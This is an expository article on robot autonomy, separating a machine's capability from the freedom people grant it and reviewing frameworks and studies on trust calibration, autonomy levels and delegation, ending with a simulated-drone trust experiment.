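# Robot capability, granted autonomy and human trust

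## What are the two meanings of autonomy?

According to *Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human Robot Interaction*, the predominant definition of autonomy in human-robot interaction research is the degree to which a robot operates without continuous supervision or intervention from a human operator. This definition is convenient because an observer can apply it by watching the operator, but it leaves out why the operator is doing nothing. The robot may be able to manage the job, or someone may have decided to leave it alone without knowing whether it can.

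*Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes two senses of autonomy. Self-sufficiency is the degree to which a machine operates without outside help, and self-directedness is the degree to which it is free from outside control. The paper illustrates self-sufficiency with the Roomba, a home robot vacuum cleaner that can clean a room on its own. It illustrates self-directedness with the early Mars rovers, which had very little of it. The rovers had some ability to act for themselves, but NASA engineers kept them under tight control and part of that ability went unused.

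*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) traces two senses of autonomy, self-sufficiency and self-directedness, to ordinary speech. The word combines the Greek for "self" and "law". In French, a person who is *autonome* is self-sufficient, meaning she can live independently without a carer. An "autonomous region" is self-directed, meaning a central government leaves it to run its own affairs. Its status does not indicate how well it runs them.

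Bradshaw and colleagues had already drawn the distinction in a 2004 chapter on adjustable autonomy, the practice of changing a machine's permissions, duties or capabilities while it is in use. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2010) report in *Coactive Design* that Bradshaw called self-sufficiency the descriptive dimension of autonomy and self-directedness the prescriptive one. They also match the two to the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's earlier terms, "independence" and "autonomy of delegation". Bradshaw's labels are helpful because people discover a machine's capability, by testing it or watching it fail, but decide how much freedom to give it.

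Theorists of software agents have not always kept the two meanings separate. In one volume on agent autonomy cited by Bradshaw and colleagues, Brainov and Hexmoor define autonomy as the degree to which an agent is independent of its surroundings or social group, while Luck and his co-authors reserve the word for agents that generate their own goals. Bradshaw and colleagues read the first definition as self-directedness and the second as self-sufficiency. Their reading of Luck is debatable, because choosing one's own goals seems at least as much a matter of freedom as of competence. If specialists can disagree about which meaning a definition uses, a buyer who reads "fully autonomous" on a brochure is unlikely to know which one the seller means.

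Neither capability nor freedom to act implies the other. An operator who gives up her power to override a robot does not change how competent it is. And however well a robot performs in tests, somebody still has to decide to let it act, because only people answer for the consequences of what a machine does and only people decide how to delegate authority to it. In Johnson and colleagues' (2010) account of the history of drones, engineers first had to make the aircraft fly stably and follow a route. Then the question became what operators were willing to let them do.

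A machine can even be fully self-sufficient without being self-directed at all. Johnson and colleagues (2011) consider a computer that draws up the options for an action, selects one, carries it out and reports the result, but a person must ask for the options, ask for a selection, approve the choice and request the report. They adapted the case from step six of a well-known ten-step scale of automation. The computer is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the task work, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it acts only at a person's direction. Someone grading it from the scale might call it semi-autonomous, which would be wrong in both senses.

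### The chart with four corners

Bradshaw and colleagues chart self-sufficiency from low to high on the horizontal axis and self-directedness from low to high on the vertical axis. They name each corner of the chart after a problem.

A machine that can do little and is allowed to do little is in the bottom-left corner, marked "burden". People have to perform or direct nearly everything themselves and look after the machine as well. A major reason engineers build more capable machines is to reduce this work.

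Over-trust is directly above it, at the top left, where people let a machine act freely in a situation that exceeds its capability. The opposite corner, at the bottom right, is under-reliance, where the machine is competent to act in the situation but human practice or policy prevents it. For example, a person may take over the controls, or designers may install an automatic rule that blocks any action they consider dangerous. Bradshaw and colleagues place the early Mars rovers in this corner because NASA, fearing the high cost of a failure, had a sizeable team of engineers manage them in detail.

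The top right contains machines with both high capability and wide freedom. Designers aim for this corner, but it also carries a warning, "not well understood". People who work beside such a machine may be unable to follow or predict what it is doing. This problem is called opacity, and matching a machine's freedom to its capability does not solve it.

The advice that goes with the chart is to move up the 45-degree diagonal from the bottom left, raising capability while keeping freedom in balance with it. Suppose a warehouse robot needs approval for every move, and its engineers greatly improve its ability to avoid obstacles. If the approval rule stays in force, the robot moves right on the chart but not up, and the investment is wasted because a supervisor must still approve every move. If the managers drop the rule before the improvement works, the robot moves up without moving right, and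 it will run into things. To stay near the diagonal, they have to relax the rule as the improvement proves reliable and tighten it again if conditions get worse. Bradshaw and colleagues therefore call the balance dynamic.

The chart has no axis for stakes, although they greatly affect where a machine belongs on it. A robot that fails once in a hundred attempts is reliable enough to clean a carpet unsupervised, but the same failure rate may be unacceptable on a spacecraft that nobody can reach to repair. Bradshaw and colleagues allow for this by asking whether capability is adequate "for the circumstances" and by mentioning disastrous errors as the typical reason for restricting a machine. Under-reliance is therefore harder to diagnose than its corner of the chart suggests. Whether NASA was too cautious with its rovers depends on what a rover could do, how likely it was to be lost if unsupervised,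 and how much that loss would have cost.

The chart is a conceptual argument. It has no units, and nobody measured robots to place them on it. The 45-degree angle is therefore figurative, because without a common scale for capability and freedom, no one can check that the two have risen by equal amounts. An earlier version appears in Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, with the corners labelled "burden", "over trusted", "under utilized" and "opaque". There it illustrates the design of an experiment in which people and a software agent collected coloured blocks in a simulated building. The experimenters deliberately excluded two of the corners. They ruled out over-trust by programming the agent never to make a mistake, and under-use by removing low-level commands as the agent's autonomy rose, so that participants could not steer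 a capable partner step by step. The experiment could therefore provide evidence about burden and opacity, but not about how often people give a machine too much or too little freedom.

### Autonomy at a task, in a situation

Bradshaw and colleagues argue against giving each machine a single point on the chart, because a machine's autonomy depends on the task and the situation. Their example is a household thermostat. Within its limited job, it has an admirable degree of both properties. It holds the temperature of a house without help or supervision, although its mechanism is about as simple as automation gets. Outside that job it quickly becomes useless. Its designers did not intend it to work as an outdoor sensor in the deep cold of Antarctica, and even at home it works only until it drifts out of adjustment. No machine or person is competent at every task in every situation, so Bradshaw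 and colleagues think the phrase "autonomous system" is strictly a misnomer.

Robots show the same dependence. Johnson and colleagues (2010) give the example of a robot that can navigate by itself, but only in an office. Johnson and colleagues (2011) discuss the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest in which driverless vehicles had to navigate a set course. Some entries could follow the road but could not cope with traffic. These cars were at best semi-autonomous over the whole course, but fully autonomous if the task was to follow an empty road. The researchers conclude that almost any machine is fully autonomous once the task is small enough, and that autonomy is a relationship between a machine, a task and a situation. A claim that a robot is autonomous is therefore incomplete until it names the task and the conditions.

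*Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots* (Sanneman and Shah, 2020) describes a partly self-driving vehicle whose developers trained it on much more motorway driving than city driving. It might do well enough without human help on the motorway but worse in town. When such a car takes an exit into a city, its capability falls within a few hundred metres, but its permissions stay the same unless a person or a rule changes them. So a machine can move off the diagonal into over-trust without any hardware fault and without anyone deciding to give it more freedom. The Antarctic thermostat is a harmless example of the same thing.

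### Trust, reliance and calibration

People decide how much freedom to give a machine based on what they believe it can do, and they may be wrong. Bradshaw and colleagues write that NASA managed its rovers so closely because the rovers' advanced capabilities "weren't fully trusted". Trust therefore links the two axes, capability and freedom, and needs its own definition.

Much of the field follows the engineering psychologists Lee and See, who define trust in *Trust in Automation* (2004) as an attitude. It is a person's expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she could lose something. Both conditions matter. If she does not depend on the machine for anything she wants, the question of trusting it does not arise.

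Mayer, Davis and Schoorman instead define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, which makes it an intention. Lee and See acknowledge that this is the most widely used definition in the study of trust between people. Some writers go further and equate trust with the risky act itself. Lee and See distinguish these ideas using a sequence from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances permit. They treat trust as the attitude and reliance, meaning what the person does with the machine, as the behaviour.

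Separating trust from reliance is useful because, as Lee and See summarize, trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, but have no time to switch it on or find that doing so isn't worth the effort. Her workload and her confidence in her own skill also affect what she does. A researcher who records only whether she switched it on could conclude that she distrusted the controller when she was just busy.

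Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the machine can do. Lee and See also chart this, with the machine's capability on the horizontal axis and the person's trust on the vertical. Trust matches capability on the diagonal, exceeds it above the line and falls short of it below. They add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how sharply a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the machine hardly changes the person's trust. Specificity is how closely trust follows particular functions of the machine, or changes in its capability from one moment to the next. The driver of Sanneman and Shah's vehicle needs specificity most of all. She needs to have high trust in its motorway driving and less in its town driving, because trust that is right only on average will not protect her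 at the motorway exit.

Readers can easily confuse the two charts because they look alike and their terms overlap. Lee and See use "overtrust" for an attitude, trust that exceeds the machine's capability, while Bradshaw and colleagues use "over-trust" for the act of giving a machine more freedom than it can handle. The attitude often leads to the act, but how much a person trusts a machine does not always match how much freedom it has. A safety driver may have grave doubts about a test car that her employer has told her not to interfere with. The car then has too much freedom, although her trust in it is well calibrated. A drone pilot may be justified in trusting an aircraft to fly unsupervised even though the law forbids it. It is clearer to use "over-trust" only for the act and to call the mistaken attitude "poorly calibrated trust".

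Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) describes two ways that reliance goes wrong, misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying too much on automation, which can lead people to monitor it badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automatic navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the potential benefit.

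Disuse can be a reasonable response to experience rather than a prejudice against machines. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause, and they trace many of these to designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of every thousand, and an alarm detects 99 per cent of faults but also sounds in one per cent of checks where there is no fault. In a thousand checks it will sound about eleven times, and only about one of those alarms will be real. An operator who learns to ignore the false alarms will probably ignore the real one too.

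Misuse corresponds roughly to over-trust on Bradshaw and colleagues' chart, and disuse to under-reliance. The match is inexact because Parasuraman and Riley are mainly concerned with operators' choices, such as when to switch automation on or off, whereas Bradshaw and colleagues also count policies that leave the operator no choice. Parasuraman and Riley use a separate term, abuse, for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people around it. They add that abuse can itself promote both misuse and disuse by operators.

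## How can capability and permission be described and measured separately?

The four-corner chart separates capability from freedom, but it does not show a manager which of a robot's jobs need better engineering and which need a different rule. Bradshaw and colleagues gave a finer description in their 2004 chapter on adjustable autonomy by sorting the actions a machine might take into overlapping sets. Some sets depend on facts about the machine and its surroundings, while others depend on what people have decided.

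Potential actions, the widest set, are all the actions that the people or programs managing the system have a description for. Possible actions are the potential actions that somebody could plausibly carry out in the present situation. Performable actions are the possible actions that this particular machine can carry out. These three sets belong to the descriptive side of autonomy. The prescriptive side includes permitted actions, which the rules or the people in charge let the machine take, and obligated actions, which they require it to take.

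Two further sets of actions combine the descriptive and the prescriptive. An action is available if it is possible and permitted, and achievable if the machine can also perform it.

Suppose a robot inspects a pumping station where 12 actions are possible. It is able to perform 8 of them and is permitted to perform 7, and 5 are in both sets.

| | The robot can perform it | The robot cannot perform it |
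|---|---|---|
| **The robot may perform it** | 5 actions: drive along the corridors, photograph the gauges, take thermal images, record the sound of the pumps, return to the charger | 2 actions: climb to the upper gallery, scrape a paint sample from a pipe |
| **The robot may not perform it** | 3 actions: close a valve, press the emergency stop, enter the control room | 2 actions: replace a fuse, weld a cracked pipe |

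All 7 permitted actions are available, but only 5 are achievable. Better legs and a sampling tool would make the other 2 achievable without any change to the rules. The robot is able to perform the 3 actions in the bottom-left cell but isn't permitted to, so using them depends on the managers' decision rather than on engineering. The managers may have good reason to refuse, since a needless emergency stop could shut the station for hours.

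Permitting a robot to do something it can't do causes no harm until the robot tries to do it. For example, a robot permitted to climb stairs that are too steep for it won't use that permission if it can recognize that they are too steep, but it may fall if it can't.

A robot can miss a duty because it is unable to perform it or because it is not permitted to, and the two failures look alike in a log. If the managers require a weekly report on the upper gallery, the robot will miss it because it cannot get there. If they require it to stop a burst pipe from flooding the floor but forbid it to close valves, it will fail because their rules conflict, and repairing the robot will not help.

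Like the chart, these sets leave out stakes, so a simple count gives photographing a gauge and closing a valve equal weight. They also record ability as yes or no, but a robot may read a gauge correctly from some positions and fail from others, so someone has to measure how often it succeeds.

### Counting successes

Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz, in *Autonomy Reconsidered*, propose a measure they call fulfilment. They start by specifying a task as a set of states that the environment can be in, some of which are goals, together with a time limit. A robot consists of hardware and a program, and from any starting state it produces a trajectory, which is a sequence of states over time. All the trajectories it can produce within the limit make up its behaviour potential. The ones that pass through a goal state make up its success potential. Fulfilment is the size of the success potential divided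 by the size of the behaviour potential:

fulfilment = successful trajectories ÷ all trajectories the robot can produce

The paper works through the calculation for a thermostat that controls an air conditioner in a room with no heater. The room may start anywhere between −30°C and 30°C, and the goal is for it to be at or below a chosen temperature within 20 minutes. If the room starts cool enough, the thermostat has already succeeded. If the room starts too warm, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which cools the room in time as long as it is powerful enough. Every trajectory then succeeds, so fulfilment is one.

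That perfect score depends heavily on the choice of goal. A room at −30°C counts as a success because the task is only to keep the room cool. If the goal were a comfortable temperature, the thermostat would fail in most cases where the room started cold, because it has no heater to turn on. Its fulfilment would then be lower, even though the device was the same.

Goodrich and colleagues use fulfilment to measure how little a robot relies on others, and the size of its success potential to measure its capability. The thermostat needs no help but can do almost nothing, so it scores very high on fulfilment and very low on success potential. Both measures belong on the self-sufficiency axis of Bradshaw and colleagues' chart. Fulfilment indicates how often the robot would need help with a given task, and the size of the success potential indicates how many ways it has of succeeding.

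Most robots have a harder task. In a grid-world simulation by the same researchers, a robot starts in the lower left corner of a 17-by-17 grid and has to reach the upper right corner through narrow gaps between walls. It moves in its chosen direction with a fixed probability and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions. It loses one point whenever it moves towards a wall and gains two for reaching the goal. The researchers computed the best policy for these rewards, meaning the best direction to choose in each square, given how heavily the robot discounts later rewards.

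In one setting, the robot moved in the intended direction only 40 per cent of the time and had 40 steps. None of its 50 trajectories reached the goal, so its fulfilment was zero. It stayed near its starting corner because the heavily discounted reward on the far side of the grid was not worth the risk of hitting a wall in the gaps. In another setting, it moved in the intended direction 90 per cent of the time, had 60 steps and barely discounted later rewards. All 50 trajectories reached the goal, so its fulfilment was one.

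The researchers changed three things at once between these settings, so comparing the two cannot show which change mattered most. The time limit was tight in the harder setting, since even a perfect run takes 32 moves. Across a wider range of settings, they found that fulfilment rose with more time, all else equal, and depended on both the robot's program and its environment. They also found that policies that were optimal for their rewards could still differ in fulfilment, so a robot may do exactly what its designers rewarded and still be unable to do the job they wanted.

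Goodrich and colleagues suggest that the same calculation could measure self-directedness. A self-directed machine needs a program for choosing its goals, so one could count how many of that program's trajectories succeed. But this would measure how well the machine directs itself when it has the chance, which is another ability. A robot has the same goal-choosing program whether its owner keeps it locked in a cupboard or lets it out.

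Permissions can still affect fulfilment if engineers write them into the program. Suppose the inspection robot reaches its target in 45 of 50 test runs, but in only 30 of 50 after its engineers forbid it to use a busy corridor. Its fulfilment drops from 0.9 to 0.6, although it drives as well as before. To measure capability, a tester would have to run the trials without the prohibition. The difference between the two figures would then show how much the rule lowers fulfilment.

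### Timing neglect

To measure fulfilment, a tester must define success in advance and run many trials. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, instead measure how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being useful. Their example is a simple robot that drives in a compass direction given by its user until it meets a tree or a rock, then stops and waits. Its effectiveness, measured as its speed towards the target, tends to fall the longer the user ignores it. The neglect time is how long the robot's effectiveness takes to drop below a minimum acceptable level set by the researchers. It is shorter when the trees and rocks are closer together.

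Attention demand is the fraction of a person's time that a robot takes up. It is the interaction time divided by the sum of the interaction time and the neglect time, which is how long the robot can be ignored. If an operator spends 1 minute instructing a robot and can then ignore it for 9 minutes, its attention demand is 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 0.1. Fan-out, the number of such robots she can run at once, is the reciprocal, 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. She could instruct ten robots for a minute each and return to the first just as its nine minutes ran out. A robot that she has to steer continuously has almost no neglect time, so its attention demand is close to 1 and she can run only one.

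Ten robots is an optimistic estimate in practice, because each interaction will probably take longer than a minute as the fleet grows. The operator has to choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it since she last looked, plan its next move and turn the plan into commands. Olsen and Goodrich think that catching up on the robot's situation probably limits fan-out most, whatever the robots can do. If interaction time grew to 2 minutes while neglect time stayed at 9, fan-out would fall to 11 ÷ 2, or 5.5. The task can also limit fan-out. If there are only two targets to reach, a third robot is no use, however little attention it needs.

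Interaction is hard to time directly because an observer cannot tell whether an operator staring at a screen is thinking about the robot or daydreaming. Olsen and Goodrich therefore propose measuring fan-out and calculating interaction effort from it. The researcher gives the operator more robots than she can manage and counts at intervals how many are working effectively. The average is the fan-out. Interaction effort is the neglect time divided by one less than the fan-out, so a neglect time of 9 minutes and a fan-out of 5.5 give 9 ÷ 4.5, or 2 minutes. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood later related fan-out to the time a robot stays active and the time a person spends interacting with it, and also used the result to calculate interaction effort.

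Researchers can also estimate attention demand by measuring how much other work the operator gets done while controlling the robot. Olsen and Goodrich cite an experiment by Crandall and Goodrich in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot under one of two control schemes. With the more autonomous scheme, people did much more arithmetic and the robot performed marginally better. The difference was statistically significant, although the experiment had very few participants.

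Whether neglect time measures capability or freedom depends on how the researcher collects it. In one method, the researcher puts the robot at a random place, gives it a random goal and times how long it keeps making acceptable progress without a user. The result depends on the robot and the difficulty of the task, so it measures self-sufficiency. In the other method, the researcher observes people using the robot and stops timing when the robot becomes ineffective or its user gives it a new instruction. This result also depends on when the user decides to step in. A user who does not trust the robot steps in sooner, so the same robot appears to tolerate less neglect.

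A figure of the second kind is therefore closer to a record of how much freedom the robot had in practice. Suppose a robot keeps going for 9 minutes when nobody interferes, but its operators typically step in after 4. The 5-minute difference might be capability left unused because the operators distrust the robot, or it might reflect their good judgement. In Olsen and Goodrich's experiments, users often saw a problem, such as the robot heading into a dead end, before the robot detected it. A robot speeding towards a dead end looks effective if the only measure is how fast it approaches the target. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher would have to check what happened when the user did not intervene, or what would have happened.

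Neglect time can also rise without the robot becoming more competent. If an engineer halves the speed of the simple robot, it takes twice as long to reach the next tree, so its user can ignore it for twice as long, but it also makes slower progress towards the target. Slowing the robot down would make sense if its task were to study the rocks and trees along the way. In either case, a buyer comparing neglect times needs to know how well the robots worked while unattended.

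### The trouble with a single scale

Designers and officials often use a single scale of levels instead of separate measures of this kind. The best-known scale comes from research on underwater vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people interact with machines that they control remotely under the sea, and set out ten ways of dividing a job between a person and a computer:

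1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests an option, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person decides whether to take it.
5. The computer carries out the action it has selected if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and tells the person in time for her to stop it.
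7. The computer does the whole job and must tell the person what it did.
8. The computer does the whole job and tells her what it did only if she asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and decides what to tell her.
10. The computer decides whether to do the job at all and whether to tell her about it.

Johnson and colleagues based their example of a fully self-sufficient computer with no self-directedness on level 6. At level 6 itself, how freely the computer acts depends on how the person overseeing it uses her veto. It is hardly self-directed if she stops nearly everything it proposes, but it acts almost as freely as a computer at level 7 if she never looks at its messages.

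Goodrich and colleagues point out that Sheridan's levels assume some capability and specify who is responsible for starting, ending or interrupting the machine's behaviour. The level does not indicate how good the computer's choices are. Of two computers at level 6, one may choose well 99 times in a hundred and the other only half the time.

The scale also measures different things at different levels. Between levels 2 and 4, the computer contributes more of the thinking. Levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the computer needs a person's consent or can act unless she objects. From level 7 to level 9, it does the same work with the same freedom to act, and only its duty to report changes. A machine can therefore move up the scale by reporting less, without becoming more capable. Bradshaw and colleagues' chart would show this change as opacity.

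Mica Endsley and David Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explains that designers had traditionally assigned each task either to a person or to a machine. Researchers became interested in levels between manual control and full automation as a way to keep operators involved, so that they would understand the situation better and have fewer problems from being out of the loop.

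In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon the debate over definitions of levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, several organizations had suggested to the task force how such definitions could guide new designs, but its members unanimously found them irrelevant to the real problems. The task force argued that people often misread Sheridan's taxonomy as meaning that a vehicle operates at one level, that autonomy consists of handing a complete task to a computer, and that each level is a harder engineering step than the one below. A real mission consists of many functions that change and overlap. A drone may hold its altitude without help while its pilot chooses the route and an analyst on the ground interprets the pictures, so no single level describes the whole mission.

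Bradshaw and colleagues add that the levels do not form a reliable order, because it is not always clear which of two actions is higher, and a machine can be low on self-sufficiency but high on self-directedness. They also object that the levels encourage designers to divide up the work, when many of the hardest problems concern how people and machines coordinate.

In *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018), Endsley argued that the level of automation remains a central design choice because it affects how people perform when they oversee a system. Kaber was more critical of the existing taxonomies in *Issues in Human–Automation Interaction Modeling*, published the same year. Kaber regarded them as mainly descriptive and wanted models that could predict how people and automation would perform together.

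The task force's case is strongest against using levels as a plan for developing or buying machines. It is much weaker against experiments in which researchers give a computer different shares of one well-defined task and measure the effect on the operator, because the task stays fixed and the researchers know what each level means. Someone buying a "level 8" vehicle has neither a fixed task nor a clear definition of the level.

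Even a scale for capability alone could not always put machines in order. Goodrich and colleagues rank one robot above another only if it succeeds everywhere the other does and in some further cases. They tested three policies in 50 trials of the difficult grid world, using the same sequence of random numbers for all three in each trial. The first policy succeeded in every trial where the second did, and in some others, so it ranked higher. The third reached the goal only twice, but one of those successes came in a trial where both of the others failed. The first policy therefore does not rank above the third, even though the first policy's fulfilment is much greater. This result makes more sense for someone assembling a team than for someone buying a single robot, because a team may benefit from a weak robot that succeeds where the strong one fails.

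Goodrich and colleagues still use Sheridan's levels to compare the benefits and drawbacks of different arrangements. When a person helps a robot, the robot succeeds more often, but the person has less attention for her own work and may succeed less often. Leaving the robot alone gives the best combined result if it can already do everything itself. Otherwise, the choice is harder. In their illustration, a robot that asks before acting achieves the most with human help, but one that acts and then reports takes up less of the person's attention and gives the better combined result. They drew these comparisons to illustrate the definitions and did not measure them in an experiment. Their reasoning still implies that the best level of automation depends on the robot's capability and on what else the person has to do.

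The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to another assumption in the single scale, that people must give up control as automation increases. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) he puts human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, and argues that designers should often aim for high levels of both. One of his examples is a digital camera, which sets the focus and exposure automatically and compensates for a shaky hand, while the photographer decides what to photograph and when.

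The two charts are compatible once somebody specifies which decisions the machine is free to make. Bradshaw and colleagues advise raising freedom along with capability, so a highly capable machine under close human control would seem to belong in their under-reliance corner. The camera does not belong there, because it has almost complete freedom over the exposure and none over the subject of the picture, and the photographer would gain nothing by changing either.

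### Freedom over means and ends

Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* analyses these decisions as parts of delegation, in which one agent relies on another to carry out part of its plan. Delegation is closed when the client specifies the task completely and expects the other agent only to execute it. It is open when the client specifies only a result or an abstract action and lets the agent choose how to achieve it. A manager at the pumping station uses closed delegation if she tells the robot to stand on a marked spot and photograph gauge 4. If she tells it to find out whether pump 4 is leaking, the delegation is open, and the robot has to choose the route, the sensor and perhaps the order of its checks.

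Openness is only one part of the robot's freedom. The manager may also leave the timing to the robot, by telling it to inspect the pump whenever that seems necessary. She may check the result herself, ask someone else to check it, let the robot check its own work, or let nobody check. She may or may not welcome help she did not ask for. A robot that photographs gauge 4 and also reports a puddle beside it has done more than its task. A robot that finds the gauge covered in dirt and takes a thermal image instead has changed the plan to serve the manager's purpose. A single entry marked "permitted" in the table of actions would not show these differences.

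Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that clients often have to delegate openly. The manager in her office does not know that a trolley is blocking the corridor, so she cannot specify every turn of the robot's route in advance. But the more the robot solves problems and chooses between alternatives, the less likely it is to do exactly what she expected, even if it is trying to help her. They therefore think a client cannot give up control completely.

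Their analysis deliberately leaves out any goals the agent might have of its own. Luck and his co-authors reserve the word "autonomous" for agents that generate such goals, so they would not call an inspection robot autonomous if it chose its own route but never its own purpose, however well it worked and however rarely anyone interfered. Under Brainov and Hexmoor's relational definition, the same robot could be largely independent of its operator and still depend heavily on a map that another machine supplies. Falcone and Castelfranchi also treat autonomy as relational, since in their model it depends on what the client delegates and how the agent takes up the task.

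Luck's definition captures a difference that the relational accounts can miss. A machine that sets its own goals presents its owner with a different problem from one that works out how to achieve the owner's goals, even if both go equally long without supervision. But the ability to generate goals does not determine how free a machine is. A robot might be able to decide that the pumps need a new inspection schedule while its managers forbid it to act on the idea. The table can therefore include choosing goals like any other action, with one entry for whether the robot can do it and another for whether it may. A manager can write these rules without settling which theory best defines "autonomy".

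*Autonomy*, the chapter by Luck and his co-authors, gives a relational account of how people might grant freedom to software. It compares an agent to an employee who discusses a task with her employer, shows that she understands the possible problems and can be told to ask for help if they arise. The more the employer trusts her to do the task correctly, the more autonomy he gives her over it. The chapter proposes that people could treat electronic agents the same way.

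## What does a person's trust in a robot respond to?

The employer in Luck and his co-authors' comparison could doubt his employee because she may lack the skill, or because she may use it for something he does not want. People can have both doubts about a robot, and each calls for different evidence. Test flights can show how often a delivery drone reaches the right address, but its owner also needs to know whether it will cut across an airfield to get there sooner.

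### Competence and intention

*Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Devitt, 2018) applies a model of trust from management research to machines. In this model, trust is a function of competence and integrity, although Devitt does not specify the function. Competence consists of skills, reliability and experience, and integrity consists of motives, honesty and character.

According to the research that Devitt reviews, a single breach of integrity may end trust between people when a single incompetent act would not. People also generalize more from integrity than from competence. A manager who catches an accountant lying about her expenses will probably doubt what she says about other things, but seeing her park badly will not make him doubt her accounting.

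Devitt thinks people are less forgiving of a machine's mistakes than of a person's, and that one error can destroy trust in a machine's competence even after a long record of success. Devitt's examples are a Google image classifier that mistook wavy lines for a starfish and the first death in a Tesla on Autopilot. The death cast doubt on the technology, although human drivers make fatal errors of perception all the time. Neither example includes a measurement of how much trust people lost.

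Integrity is harder to apply to a machine, since few robots have anything that could be called honesty or character. Devitt suggests that it may matter more in the engineers and companies responsible for the robot. A passenger could then trust a car's manufacturer to report faults honestly without believing that the car is honest. But a robot does have an intention in a limited sense, because it is programmed to pursue an objective, which may differ from its user's. Lee and See's account of trust allows for this by distinguishing a machine's performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why its designers built it). They expect trust based on several of these to be more stable than trust based on one.

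*Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes a series of word-sorting studies that tested whether people themselves make such distinctions. In the first, participants placed 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", on a scale between trust in an agent's capacity and personal trust. Malle and Ullman expected two dimensions but found four. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 terms into two to six groups of their own choosing, without labels. About three quarters used four or more groups, and the names they gave the groups suggested a fifth dimension, benevolence.

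The current questionnaire has 20 items in five subscales. Two subscales (reliable and competent) measure performance trust, and the other three (ethical, transparent and benevolent) measure moral trust. Respondents can answer "Does Not Fit" to any item, so they don't have to rate, for example, the kindness of a simple machine. They choose this answer more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items.

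When people rate an actual robot, correlations between the five subscales are often above 0.5, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. People may therefore have a more detailed concept of trust than they use when they judge a particular machine. Malle and Ullman note that correlated scales can still respond to different events. In the final study of Ullman's dissertation, information about an agent's kindness changed the benevolence scores more than the others. In *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle tested the earlier four-part version on 798 people in 32 conditions, changing the robot's behaviour for better or worse on one dimension at a time. They also report evidence that the components are distinguishable.

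Researchers can easily overstate such a separation when a study is small. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports a much smaller experiment in which an operator secretly controlled a 32-centimetre humanoid that first violated people's trust and then tried to repair it. Technical problems left usable data from only 14 of the 24 participants. Moral trust fell significantly after the violation (p = 0.003), while the change in performance trust was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). With so few people, this second result does not show that performance trust stayed the same.

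The effect of competence on trust may also depend on perceived intentions. *When Does Competence Matter?* (Zheng, Wang and Pinto, 2023) found that, between people, competence increases trust only if the other person's character seems good. This makes sense, because skill makes a person with bad intentions more dangerous. If the same holds for robots, an engineer who improves a robot's skills will gain little trust from people who think it is pursuing the wrong objective.

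### A drone with a taste for risk

Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019) varied a robot's capability and intention separately in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*. They recruited 400 people online to play a game with a simulated drone, which had to search for targets in one of two places that differed in weather and number of targets. In each round, the participant could let the drone choose the place or give up some points to choose for it. Half of the participants believed they were working with a robot and half believed another player was steering the drone, but software made the drone's choices in both groups.

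The capable drone succeeded every time in clear weather, 83 per cent of the time in rain and 66 per cent in a thunderstorm. The less capable one succeeded 66 per cent of the time in clear weather and never in rain or thunderstorms. Each drone came in two versions with different "intentions". One went after the larger number of targets even when failure was likely, and the other avoided risk. Participants saw the outcome of each search and then rated the drone's capability, its willingness to take risks and their overall trust in it on scales from 0 to 100.

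Participants could tell the drones apart, though imperfectly. On average, they rated the capable drones 52 for capability and the others 29, and they rated the bold drones 66 for risk-taking and the cautious ones 42. At the end, participants had to say which of the four types they had worked with. In the robot group, between 53 and 70 per cent identified each type correctly, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

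The cautious, less capable drone was the hardest to recognize. Among the participants who believed a person was steering it, only a quarter identified it correctly, and more than half thought it was capable. Xie and colleagues note that this drone tended to choose the safer place and so succeeded more often. A robot's success rate therefore depends on the jobs it takes on as well as its ability, so an owner who sees only the success rate may give it harder jobs than it can manage.

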